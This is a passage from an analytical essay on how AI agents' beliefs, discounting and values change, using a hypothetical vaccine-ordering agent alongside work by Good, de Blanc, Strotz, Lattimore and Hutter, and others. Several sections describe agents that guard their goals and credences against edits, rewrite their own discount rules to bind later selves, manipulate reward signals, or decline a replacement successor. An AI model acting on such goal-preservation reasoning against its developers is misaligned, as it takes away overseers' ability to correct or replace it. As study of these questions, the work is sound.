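The proof requires the averages in the first two rows to equal the vaccines' present values. They do, because the agent can't expect evidence to raise or lower its credence on average. Its credence in strain X will be 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.3 with probability 0.4, which averages to the present 0.6. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to uncertain evidence and Jeffrey conditioning, so a smudged scan is worth looking at too.

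A perfect test is worth more. It has a 0.6 chance of revealing strain X, in which case the agent would order A and save 100 people, and a 0.4 chance of revealing strain Y, in which case the agent would order B and save 90. The expected number of people saved is 96, compared with 68 without the test.

Before the perfect test, the agent knows there is a 0.4 chance it will end up preferring vaccine B, which it now considers the worse choice. A faulty chip that made it order B with the same probability, whichever strain was spreading, would threaten its goals in a way the test does not. With the chip, the agent would expect to save 0.6 × 68 + 0.4 × 60 = 64.8 lives, fewer than the 68 it expects from ordering A, so it should have the chip repaired.

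The test is equally likely to make the agent order B, but it does so only when B is the right vaccine. The agent already prefers to order B if strain Y is spreading, so it can approve of its later preference without knowing what that preference will be, because it knows what would produce it. An agent writing its successor can reason the same way. It needs to know that the successor will count lives and follow the evidence, but not which vaccine the successor will order.

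### Beliefs without good evidence

Good's result depends on its assumptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false". Suppose a technician who has learned nothing about the outbreak changes the 0.6 in the agent's memory to 0.3. The edited agent would order B because of its new belief, with its utility function unchanged. By the present agent's credences, this would lose 8 lives, as many as the side-effects edit would. An agent that protects its goals therefore has the same reason to protect its credences from such changes.

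If the technician had seen a laboratory result, the proposed edit would be evidence, and the agent should trust it as much as it trusts the technician. It would still be better for the agent to ask for the result, because it could then work out how large a change the result justified and would know what to do if the laboratory later withdrew the report.

The evidence behind a legitimate change can be hard to name. Bradley was told that a magpie with young in its nest may dive-bomb an intruder. He became more confident that a magpie with young would attack, but his credence that any given magpie had young stayed the same. He couldn't easily identify a single fact he had learned about magpies that implied this change. Similarly, the vaccine agent may learn from a specialist that strain Y, if it spreads, will mostly infect children. It can accept this without changing its credence that strain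 Y will spread. Bradley calls this kind of update Adams conditioning. The change is legitimate because the specialist is more likely to make the claim if it is true.

A deceiver can exploit an agent's willingness to learn. Suppose the maker of vaccine B repeats the unreliable test until one result points to Y, and sends the agent only that result. Taken by itself, the result would lower the agent's credence in strain X to 0.3. But the maker would eventually have got such a result whichever strain was spreading, so receiving it is no evidence about the strain. An agent that understands what the maker did will keep its credence at 0.6 and order A.

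An agent that mistakes the result for an ordinary test result will order B. Before opening the envelope, it would have expected the information to raise the number of lives it saves from 68 to 80.4. Under its original credences about the strains, the expected number is only 60. The proof is still valid, but the value it assigns to information depends on the agent's beliefs about where the information comes from, and here those beliefs are wrong. An agent that knows it is easily fooled in this way may do better to send the envelope back unopened.

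Gathering information also has downsides. The perfect test saves 28 more lives in expectation, so if waiting a week for the result would lose 30, the agent should order vaccine A today. Some information isn't worth even a small loss because it can't change the decision. If the agent's credence in strain X were 0.95, a result from the unreliable test pointing to Y would lower it only to about 0.84. The agent would still order A, which is the better choice until the credence falls below about 0.54. Less obviously, a test may help spread the disease if ordering it alarms the public and sends people crowding into clinics.

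### Information that changes the learner

In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2009) describe the usual assumption in economics and political science that people's fundamental preferences are fixed and that their preferences between options change only through learning. They object that this leaves out changes caused by experiences and psychological shifts. These changes can also happen alongside learning.

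For example, a sociable man might lose his taste for company after reading a letter about his friend's death. The letter gives him a good reason to stop reserving a seat for his friend, but no reason to enjoy dinners less.

Bradley mentions someone who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. The experience will probably affect more than his beliefs about snakes, and it may change his conditional preferences. A neighbour's warning would have given him the same information without the fright. But the news would hurt the man with the letter however he received it.

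Good's proof assumes that the agent who uses the information will still have the present agent's utility function. Suppose the vaccine agent can identify the strain with certainty, but only by retraining itself on thousands of clinical notes. The retraining has a one in four chance of also scrambling its utility function, in which case the agent will choose a vaccine by tossing a coin. A coin toss is worth 64 expected lives, so retraining is worth 0.75 × 96 + 0.25 × 64 = 88, well above the 68 expected without it.

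An agent that wants to preserve its goals may knowingly risk them to learn something. In this one decision, it should accept the retraining unless the chance of scrambling its utility function is above 87.5%. The threshold is this high because only one decision is at stake and even a coin toss does fairly well. If the agent had years of orders ahead of it, it would have much more to lose from a scrambled utility function and a strong reason to look for a way to get the same information without the retraining.

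### Possibilities the agent had never considered

Conditioning redistributes credence among possibilities the agent already has in mind. It doesn't cover the discovery of a new possibility, which philosophers call awareness growth. Suppose the agent has thought only of strains X and Y when a hospital reports a new strain, Z. The agent can't condition on Z spreading, because it had no credences conditional on that possibility.

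Bradley has proposed a conservative rule for this case. The agent should keep its old credences and desirabilities, conditional on one of the old possibilities being true. Its credences in strains X and Y must therefore stay in the ratio of 3 to 2, and if one of those strains is spreading, A is still worth 68 and B 60. Philosophers call the part of the rule about credences Reverse Bayesianism.

Suppose vaccine A would save 10 people from strain Z and vaccine B would save 50. If the agent gives strain Z a credence of 0.2, then strain X gets 0.48 and strain Y gets 0.32. Vaccine A would save an expected 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 10 = 56.4 people, and vaccine B would save 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58, so the agent switches to B. If it gives strain Z a credence of 0.1 instead, it still prefers A, by 62.2 to 59. The rule doesn't determine which credence is right, so it doesn't determine which vaccine the agent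 should order.

The rule can also be too conservative. Suppose the agent favoured strain X because of readings from a machine, and it now realises for the first time that a contaminated chemical could have produced the same readings. It should become less confident in strain X relative to strain Y, but the rule requires the ratio of its confidence in the two to stay the same. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of Bradley's rule gives the right results. She thinks we also need to consider the attitudes an agent is disposed to have towards possibilities it has not yet thought of. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, discusses such challenges to his account of growing awareness.

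de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, denies that ordinary Bayesian theory needs amending here. In her view, awareness growth always makes an agent better at telling possibilities apart. This fits an agent that had kept some credence for "another strain" and can now divide it between strain Z and the rest. It seems less natural for an agent whose programmers gave it a list with two entries.

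Whichever view is right, Good's argument is less reassuring here. The agent can't average over discoveries it can't describe, so it can't calculate in advance that they will help. It can still notice that earlier discoveries of this kind led it to save more lives. Once it knows about strain Z, it can also explain its switch to B in terms of its original goal, because a life saved from strain Z counts as much as any other.

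### When a goal loses its meaning

Some discoveries make it unclear what the agent should count. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "ontology" for an agent's model of its environment, including the environment's possible states and the things it contains. Programmers often define an agent's goal in terms of this model. If the agent later adopts a better model, the goal may not be well defined in it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

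His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but if the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms at all. The agent has to work out what its old goal means in the new model before it can plan.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by the input the agent's sensors receive, since that input stays the same however the agent explains it. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory. Designers want the agent to bring about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may also find ways to manipulate the signal.

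He proposes to translate the utility function instead. For each state s in the new model, a map φ gives a probability distribution over the old states o that might correspond to it. The new state then gets the average utility of those old states:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

To find a good map, de Blanc adds a second one from the old model to the new. With good maps, you can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the prediction back, and the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The models should also agree on what the agent will see, and both tests should work in the other direction too. A computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The method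 uses only the structure of the models, so the states' names don't matter.

He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, old cell 4. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The last column of the table shows his map applied to a goal he does not consider, standing in old cell 3.

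| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Under the translation, de Blanc's goal becomes reaching the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. He allows that someone might also argue for stopping one step short of that end, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

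The goal of standing in old cell 3 is less straightforward. That cell was two steps from the left end, which is cell 3 in the new corridor, and one step from the right end, which is now cell 4. The map gives cell 4 full value and cell 3 about half. This would suit a programmer who wanted the agent next to a door at the right end, but not one who wanted it under a lamp two steps from the left end. The old utility function was a list of four numbers and did not record the programmer's reason.

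The vaccine agent could have the same problem. Suppose its medical model divides patients into the living, whose hearts and brains both work, and the dead. It then learns that a machine can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. Suppose 12 of the 68 people it expected vaccine A to save would end up in this condition, and none of the 60 it expected vaccine B to save. If a beating heart is enough for a patient to count as alive, A still saves more people, 68 to 60. If a working brain is necessary, B saves more, 60 to 56. If each of the 12 counts as half a life, A saves more, 62 to 60.

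De Blanc's method might well give a half, because such a patient is like a living one in some respects and like a dead one in others. But the method compares how the two models predict events and observations, so it can show that two states behave alike, but not that they matter equally.

Whether the old goal determines the translation therefore depends on the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incomplete preferences that can be completed in only one way, those that can be completed in several, and those that can't be completed at all. In the last case, for example, a person may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids in Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. The right end of the corridor is close to having only one sensible translation. An agent that accepts that translation is doing much the same as one that reads a laboratory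 report, and it has the same reason to accept the resulting preferences.

The 12 patients allow several translations. None of them counts as a loss under the agent's old utility function, which assigned no values to the cases in which they differ. Goal preservation therefore gives the agent no reason to resist any of these translations or to choose one over another, so whoever chooses adds something new to the agent's values. With de Blanc's method, the choice could depend partly on chance. His program started from random values and found several different solutions that small adjustments could not improve, and he kept the best of ten runs.

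De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and it would take too much computation for large ones. He also suggests that programmers could do the translating before they switch the agent on, by giving it a range of possible ontologies, with a probability for each, and extending its utility function to all of them. Discovering that the corridor has five cells would then be like discovering that strain Y is spreading. The agent could work out in advance what each discovery would be worth, and Good's argument would apply again. This works only for ontologies that the programmers included. The vaccine agent's programmers would have had to think of the patients on machines before it did, and decide how to count them.

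## Changes that come from a new standpoint

An agent can also reverse a preference without learning anything new or changing what it cares about. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, the same people would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. The sums and dates are the same in both choices, but the dates are now closer. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this as an example of a plan that changes over time.

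### Two ways to discount the future

To discount an outcome is to give it less weight because it comes later. Suppose the vaccine agent can pay for only one of two campaigns. The first would save 50 people in month 10, the second would save 80 people in month 12, and the agent is certain of both figures. Its programmers wanted it to act quickly, so they gave it this rule:

Value = lives / (1 + n)

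Here n is the number of months between the choice and the outcome. This is a case of hyperbolic discounting, which in general multiplies an outcome's value by 1 / (1 + κn). A larger κ means a steeper discount.

| Month of choice | 50 lives in month 10 | 80 lives in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.55 | 6.15 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 26.7 |

The agent prefers the second campaign until month 7, but by month 8 it prefers the first. It switches because the extra two months raise the divisor only from 11 to 13 when viewed from month 0, but from 1 to 3 when viewed from month 10.

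Exponential discounting removes the same proportion of value for each month of delay:

Value = lives / (1 + r)ⁿ

At a rate r of 10% a month, the campaigns are worth 19.3 and 25.5 in month 0, and 50 and 66.1 in month 10. Both values grow by 10% a month as the campaigns approach, so the second stays 32% ahead and the agent never switches. (Computer scientists usually write the discount as γⁿ, with γ = 1 / (1 + r), and call it geometric.)

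An exponential discounter can be impatient. If the agent discounts at 30% a month, the second campaign is worth only 47.3 in month 10, and the agent prefers the first campaign at every date. Callender complains in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that people blame hyperbolic discounters for impatience, when the two kinds of discounter differ in the shape of their discount curves, not the steepness.

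### Which discounting keeps a plan

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) explained why the shape matters by distinguishing two reasons a person might give extra weight to champagne on 26 September. One reason is that it is his birthday, and this stays the same as the date approaches. The other is that the date is near, and this grows stronger. The difference doesn't matter in theories that treat the present as fixed, but it does when a person reconsiders his plans.

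Strotz proved that if people discount the future based only on its distance from the present, the discount must be exponential for them always to keep to their earlier plans. Suppose someone decides in 1956 how to divide his spending between 1957 and 1958. In 1957 he will keep to that decision only if he gives the two years the same relative weight as he did in 1956. Exponential discounting guarantees this for every pair of years because its rate is constant.

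Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to artificial agents whose discounting may change with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent, meaning that it never abandons a plan merely because time has passed, if and only if for every k there is a number α(k) such that:

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

To stay consistent, an agent must at each later step use its original weights multiplied by a single number, since this multiplication can't alter any choice. Programmers can therefore choose almost any weights if they attach them to fixed dates. For example, an agent that counts only lives saved before month 24 is consistent, but one that counts only lives saved in the next 24 months may not be. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) mentions a consistent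 scheme under which an agent looks further ahead as it ages.

A moving horizon can make an agent put off collecting a reward forever. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 if it waits until the second, 3/4 if it waits until the third, and so on. It cares only about the present step and the next one. At each step, waiting once more would bring a larger reward, so it waits and never collects anything. An agent with geometric discounting and a γ of 0.9 would value the first four options at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it would collect at the third step.

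Many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter say that serious trouble of this kind seems rare, presumably because few games offer rewards that keep growing like this. They also prove that small departures from consistency do little damage, since the loss, measured by the agent's first set of weights, is at most roughly the sum of the changes in its weights from step to step. Rounding errors in a geometric discount are therefore harmless.

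### Binding a later self

Suppose the vaccine agent knows in month 0 that it will change its mind by month 8. Strotz describes two strategies for people in this position. They can precommit, which means removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it, as Odysseus did when he told his crew to tie him up and ignore his pleas. Strotz himself precommitted by having his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest on the money. The other strategy is to plan consistently, which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow.

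If the agent does nothing, it will end up running the first campaign, which it now values at 4.55. If it precommits to the second by signing a binding contract, it gets 6.15. It should sign even if the supplier charges so much that the second campaign will save only 60 people, because 60 / 13 is 4.62, which is still more than 4.55.

Now suppose that no contract is available, but the agent could spend the whole budget today and save 5 people. This is worth 5, less than the second campaign but more than the first. An agent that trusted itself would wait for the second campaign, but one that foresees its change of mind knows that waiting will lead to the first, so it spends the money now. It saves 5 people when it could have saved 50 or 80 by waiting, because it reasons correctly about its own future behaviour.

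Lattimore and Hutter analyse such cases as a game in which the agent at each step is a separate player with its own weights. They prove that, under mild assumptions, there is always a policy from which no player gains by deviating alone. There may be several such policies. The agent that waited forever has two, one that collects the reward at the first odd-numbered step and one that collects it at the first even-numbered step. The theory does not determine which policy the players should choose, and Lattimore and Hutter give this as another reason to build time-consistent agents.

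### What a self-modifying agent would keep

Unlike Odysseus, a software agent can rewrite its own rule. In month 0 it can make the month-0 standpoint permanent by redefining n as the number of months from month 0 to the outcome, no matter when it makes the choice. In month 10 its successor will still value the campaigns at 50 / 11 = 4.55 and 80 / 13 = 6.15, and it will run the second.

This is better than a contract, because the successor can still learn. Strotz thought that people seldom precommit, because they are uncertain about the future and will give something up to keep their options open. If the successor discovers in month 9 that the second campaign would save only 55 people, it will value that campaign at 4.23 and switch to the first. A contract would have held it to the worse campaign. Strotz believed that upbringing occasionally changes people in a similar way, by replacing a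 child's steep discounting with a constant rate.

So the agent has to change its rule to keep its ranking of the two campaigns. An engineer who compared the code before and after the edit would conclude that the agent had changed its goal, while one who compared its choice in month 10 with its plan in month 0 would conclude that it had kept it. Omohundro's argument for goal preservation supports the edit, because an agent in month 0 judges its possible successors by its preferences at that time. This conflict does not arise in the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, because their agents discount geometrically.

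Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, makes the conflict precise with three conditions adapted from work by the economist Yoram Halevy. Consistency requires an agent to rank the same dated outcomes the same way as time passes. Invariance requires its ranking to stay the same if the outcomes and the moment of choice all shift in time by the same amount. Stationarity requires its ranking at a single moment to stay the same if both outcomes are delayed by the same amount.

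| Agent | Consistency | Invariance | Stationarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, counting from the present | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic, counting from month 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Exponential | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any two of the three conditions imply the third, so an agent that violates stationarity must violate at least one of the others. The unedited vaccine agent applies the same rule every month and breaks its plans, while the edited agent keeps its plans, but only by treating month 0 as special.

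Most experiments on people's time preferences ask subjects only once, so they test stationarity and don't show whether anyone will later change their mind. Callender cites a field experiment in rural Nigeria that asked people twice. About 43% violated consistency, but only around half of these also violated stationarity. Violations of invariance were the most common.

The preference the agent makes permanent depends on when it can first edit its own code. If it gains access in month 8, it will prefer the first campaign by then and will make that preference permanent instead. Two identical agents could end up with opposite policies because one gained access earlier.

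The edited agent would also become oddly patient. In month 100, the original rule would divide the value of a life saved two months later by 3. The edited rule divides it by 103 and the value of a life saved immediately by 101, so the delay reduces the value by only about 2%. The programmers wanted an agent that acts quickly, but after eight years it would wait two months for a 3% improvement. With an exponential discount, the agent would have had no reason to edit the rule and would have remained as impatient as they made it.

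### Goals that refer to "me" and "now"

Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. The vaccine agent's original rule contains a hidden "now", because it measures delay from the moment of choice. A hidden "here" or "me" has similar effects when software makes copies of itself.

Suppose the agent runs in Northport and counts a life saved outside the town where it is running as half a life. A batch of doses could save 60 people in Northport or 80 in Southport. The agent values these at 60 and 40, so it sends the doses to Northport. An exact copy running in Southport values them at 30 and 80, so it sends the doses to Southport. If the agent foresees this before it makes the copy, it has reason to replace "here" with "Northport" in the copy's code, just as it replaced the present with month 0.

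The goal "maximise my reward from now on" contains two indexicals, "my" and "from now on". "From now on" is harmless by itself, because past rewards are the same whatever the agent does next. "My" causes more trouble because, if the agent copies itself exactly, the copy will try to increase its own reward, and the two will compete if both need the same computer. The original would do better to give the copy a different goal, such as maximising the reward of the machine with the original's serial number.

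It is harder to decide whether an agent should accept a successor that replaces it, because the answer depends on what "my reward" means. If the upgraded program counts as "me", its rewards count too, and the agent should welcome an upgrade that increases them. If "me" refers only to the present version, that version's rewards end when the upgrade begins, so the agent has no reason to accept it, however much more capable the successor would be. Programmers who never expected the machine to change may not have decided which meaning they intended.

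The goal "save as many lives as possible" doesn't refer to a particular agent or time. A copy with this goal ranks outcomes as the original does, wherever and whenever it runs, so the original can hand over its work without editing the goal. Bostrom claims that a program that can copy itself has little reason to mind losing one copy. That fits programs with goals of this kind, but not a program that wants reward for itself, since each copy would want the reward for itself rather than for the original.

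Strotz compared one person over time to a family of brothers who control an estate in turn. The oldest brother divides the estate's yearly income among them, and each of them cares about all the brothers but not equally. Each year the oldest dies and the next takes over, with favourites of his own. The brother in charge may set up a trust that his successors cannot undo, or he may give extra to his favourites while he still can. Strotz thought this likeness makes it hard to say which wishes should count when a person's earlier and later wishes conflict.

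### Whether the reversal is irrational

Many philosophers think the agent is mistaken even before any reversal. As Callender notes, John Rawls held that an outcome's timing is not in itself a rational ground for caring more or less about it. Henry Sidgwick thought that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could be equally sure of them. This view, called temporal neutrality, requires a discount rate of zero in its strictest form. Greene recommends that rate in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, a reply to Callender. According to *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias*, most contemporary economists object to favouring the near future only when it makes people inconsistent over time.

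A temporally neutral agent can still discount for uncertainty, and to an observer this can look like hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the vaccine agent has no preference for saving lives earlier but thinks the government may cancel its programme. It estimates that the programme has a probability of 1 / (1 + n) of surviving for n months. In month 0, the expected number of lives saved is 4.55 for the first campaign and 6.15 for the second, the same as before.

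In month 10, however, the agent knows that the programme has survived so far. Conditioning on this raises its probability of survival to month 12 from 1/13 to 11/13. The agent now expects the second campaign to save 67.7 people, compared with 50 for the first, so it keeps to its plan. Only the agent with the hidden "now" reverses its preference. The two agents gave the same answers in month 0, so an observer who asked them only then could not have told them apart.

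The reversal itself is usually argued to be irrational because others can exploit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap. A dealer can trade her the same three stamps indefinitely, collecting ten cents each time. Likewise, a broker with the rights to both campaigns could charge the vaccine agent a small fee in month 0 to exchange the first campaign for the second, and another in month 8 to change back. The agent would then have the campaign it started with and less money.

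Callender replies that someone can exploit a person in this way only by knowing that she will change her mind and at what prices, and few of us ever meet anyone who knows this. This reply is less reassuring for software, because a rival who gets hold of the agent's code can run it with the clock set to month 8 and see what it will pay.

Preference reversals may also come from looking ahead, not only from impulsiveness. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a truly forward-looking person must consider her overall well-being in every future period, which includes more than her utility in that period, and that doing so necessarily makes her time-inconsistent.

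Parfit's account of successive selves offers another defence of discounting, but only for benefits to oneself. It would justify discounting for weaker connections between selves, which often but not always come with the passage of time. A program that was heavily retrained last night might have much more reason to discount on this ground than one that runs unchanged for ten years. The people whom the second campaign would save are not later selves of the vaccine agent, so the agent's weak connection to its own future gives it no reason to count them for less.

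The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *Time-Slice Rationality*, arguing that, for judging rationality, the relation between one person at two times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. In *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman summarises the view as the claims that every requirement of rationality concerns how someone is at a single time, and that beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in your reasoning as beliefs about other people's attitudes.

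On this view, the agent in month 10 can prefer a different campaign from the one it preferred in month 0 without violating any requirement, just as two people can disagree without violating one. The agent in month 0 may still prevent its later self from choosing, for the same reason that it would stop a stranger from cancelling the second campaign.

Callender reports that Hedden considered and rejected a requirement that a rational person's ultimate preferences, which rank completely specific possibilities, never change. This requirement would have directly supported goal preservation. Callender adds that it would be impossible to test, because someone can always redescribe a changed preference as the result of a deeper one that stayed the same. For example, the vaccine agent's ultimate preferences changed if "80 lives in month 12" describes a possibility completely, but not if the description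 must also include how far away month 12 is.

Callender doubts both conditions that lead to the exponential standard. Consistency requires people to honour earlier preferences even though their tastes, knowledge and values may have changed since. If someone said he was buying a bright orange car because he had wanted one ten years ago, we would find him odd rather than rational. Invariance requires people to ignore the calendar date, but people age and have limited lifespans, and these facts are hard to separate from the mere passage of time. Callender would rather treat time as we treat space. People care how far they live from a rubbish dump because of the smell and the road, without adding a separate discount for distance itself.

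These doubts are more persuasive for people than for the vaccine agent. In the example, nothing happens between month 0 and month 10 except that time passes, and the agent has no tastes that mature with age. Callender concedes that the exponential standard works best in such cases, such as when someone sets an alarm at night and can assume he will be much the same person in the morning. He also discusses Katie Steele's suggestion to build preferences about particular dates into the value of the outcomes, and to criticize only preferences that flip as the present moves. This would excuse the edited agent, whose weights stay attached to dates, but not the original one.

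Even if Hedden is right and the preference in month 10 is perfectly rational, the agent in month 0 will prevent it if it can, because it expects that preference to lead to a campaign worth 4.55 instead of 6.15. Programmers who want to make that decision themselves have to do so before the agent can edit its own rule. They need to choose a constant discount rate or none, and write the names and dates they mean in place of "me" and "now".

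## How basic evaluations change

Dietrich and List give the example of a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote the rest of his life to charity. Some of his basic evaluations seem to have changed. His new preferences are hard to explain by anything he learned, because he already knew that people die and that many are poor. He also isn't simply applying the same rule at a later date.

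Describing such a change raises two problems. A new basic preference may be inconsistent with old ones, so the agent must work out which to give up. The crash may also change one person's values but not those of the passenger in the next seat, and there must be some reason for the difference. The generalised conditioning and minimal-change models address the problem of consistency. The reason-based and commitment models also try to explain why preferences change.

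### Revising desirabilities

Bradley's rules for learning let evidence change an agent's credences while its conditional preferences stay fixed. Generalised conditioning lets the agent's tastes change as well. The input is a list of possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, with a new credence and a new desirability for each. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives the two equations that then fix the agent's attitude to any other claim C. The one for credences is Jeffrey's rule. With v for the agent's old desirabilities, and q and w for its new credences and desirabilities, the other is:

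w(C) = Σ [v(C and Eᵢ) + w(Eᵢ) − v(Eᵢ)] × q(Eᵢ | C)

To apply the rule, the agent takes the old value of C combined with each possibility, adds the change in its liking for that possibility, and averages the results using its new credences. This produces a complete new set of credences and desirabilities.

Suppose the vaccine agent comes to care more about children, and now adds 15 points to any outcome in which most of the people saved are children. It thinks this has a probability of 0.2 if it orders vaccine A and 0.6 if it orders B, whichever strain is spreading. In the same week, a report lowers its credence in strain X from 0.6 to 0.55. There are now four possibilities to consider, since either strain may be spreading and most of those saved may or may not be children. For vaccine B the sum is:

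0.33 × 55 + 0.22 × 40 + 0.27 × 105 + 0.18 × 90 = 71.5

The first term covers the case where the strain is X and most of the people saved are children. Its probability is 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, and its value is the 40 lives that B saves from strain X plus the extra 15 points.

| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either change | 68 | 60 |
| New credences only | 64 | 62.5 |
| New values only | 71 | 69 |
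| Both | 67 | 71.5 |

Neither change alone would make the agent switch to B, but both together would. So there may be no single answer to whether an agent switched because of its evidence or because of its values.

When beliefs stay the same, q is just the old credence function p, and the equation for desirabilities becomes simpler:

w(C) = v(C) + Σ [w(Eᵢ) − v(Eᵢ)] × p(Eᵢ | C)

When the agent's taste for a possibility changes, each option's value changes by that amount multiplied by the probability of the possibility given the option. In the third row of the table, for example, the value of vaccine A is 68 + 0.2 × 15 = 71.

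The equations work only if the agent's conditional preferences stay fixed. They stay fixed here because the agent adds the same 15 points whichever vaccine it ordered. If it counted each child as one and a half lives instead, the bonus would be bigger for a vaccine that saved 100 people than for one that saved 40. The model would then need a longer list of possibilities that also recorded how many children each outcome saved. According to Grüne-Yanoff, some suitable list exists for any change from one consistent set of attitudes to another. This makes the model very general, but it also means the equations alone can't show that a change was irrational. Someone first has to establish which attitudes the agent revised directly and which it revised as a result.

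Generalised conditioning also assumes that the agent has a settled attitude to everything. To cover agents that don't, Bradley treats an undecided person as a group of "avatars", each with complete attitudes. A student who can't choose between biology and sociology has one avatar that values biology at 10 and sociology at 5, and another that reverses those values. She makes up her mind when she loses one of the avatars. The model doesn't explain which one she will lose, or why the vaccine agent gave children 15 extra points and not 50.

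### The smallest consistent change

A diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After sampling the menus again, she finds that she prefers Chinese to Afghan. She can't simply add this to her other preferences, because they would then run in a circle. Grüne-Yanoff lists the three ways in which she could make her ranking consistent again:

| New ranking | Old comparisons reversed |
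|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

The minimal-change model, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed and Grüne-Yanoff defends, rejects the last of these. It adapts AGM, a standard logic of belief revision named after its three inventors' initials. The model takes a single new preference and returns whichever consistent ranking reverses the fewest of the agent's old comparisons.

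Hansson distinguishes four operations. In revision, the agent adopts a new preference, as the diner does. In contraction, it loses a preference. Addition brings in a new alternative, such as a Greek restaurant that opens next door, and subtraction removes an alternative, such as a restaurant that has closed.

Two of the diner's possible new rankings are equally close to her old one, so counting reversals doesn't determine which she should adopt. Hansson proposes a priority index, which records the alternatives that the experience has given her reason to reconsider. Preferences about these should change first. If the tasting made the diner reconsider only Afghan food, she should keep preferring Bangladeshi to Chinese and move Afghan to the bottom. But someone has to supply this information, because her old ranking doesn't contain it.

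Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. First, working out what consistency requires takes effort, and carrying it out may take more, since people often find that an appetite or addiction still moves them after they have decided to give it up. Second, preferences store the results of past thinking. A person may have forgotten why she came to prefer one doctor to another, but her preference still reflects her conclusion. Third, some uses of preferences require them to be stable. They form part of a person's identity, and nobody can carry out a long plan if the preferences by which she judges it keep changing.

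These reasons don't apply equally well to software. An agent that can edit its own code might drop an unwanted preference with almost no effort, and it could record why it adopted each of its preferences. But it would still need stable preferences to finish anything that took longer than a day.

The principle permits large changes if there are reasons for them. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef and serve similar food. Then whatever led the diner to prefer Chinese food to Afghan is probably also a reason to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, so the ranking that reverses all three comparisons may be the most sensible. Grüne-Yanoff admits that the minimal-change model can't easily represent a reason of the form "if this preference changes, that one must change as well".

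### Grüne-Yanoff's case against the Bayesian model

Generalised conditioning doesn't help the diner choose between the three rankings. It requires a new desirability for each restaurant as input, so she has to decide where Bangladeshi food belongs before she can use the equations. Grüne-Yanoff finds this unrealistic because he would have to reassess all 23 items on the menu at his favourite lunch place after changing his mind about two. Generalised conditioning also doesn't determine how one reversal should affect his other preferences, which is what he wanted to know.

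One might repair the model by selecting the new desirabilities most similar to the old, but the result depends on how one measures similarity. Counting how many options get a new desirability can give odd results. If there were four restaurants, moving the favourite from first place to last would count as one reassignment, even though it reverses three comparisons. Adding up how far all the desirabilities move doesn't help in the diner's case, because her three possible rankings come out equally far from the old one, including the ranking that reverses every comparison. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that one should count pairwise comparisons, since these are what the agent has to give up.

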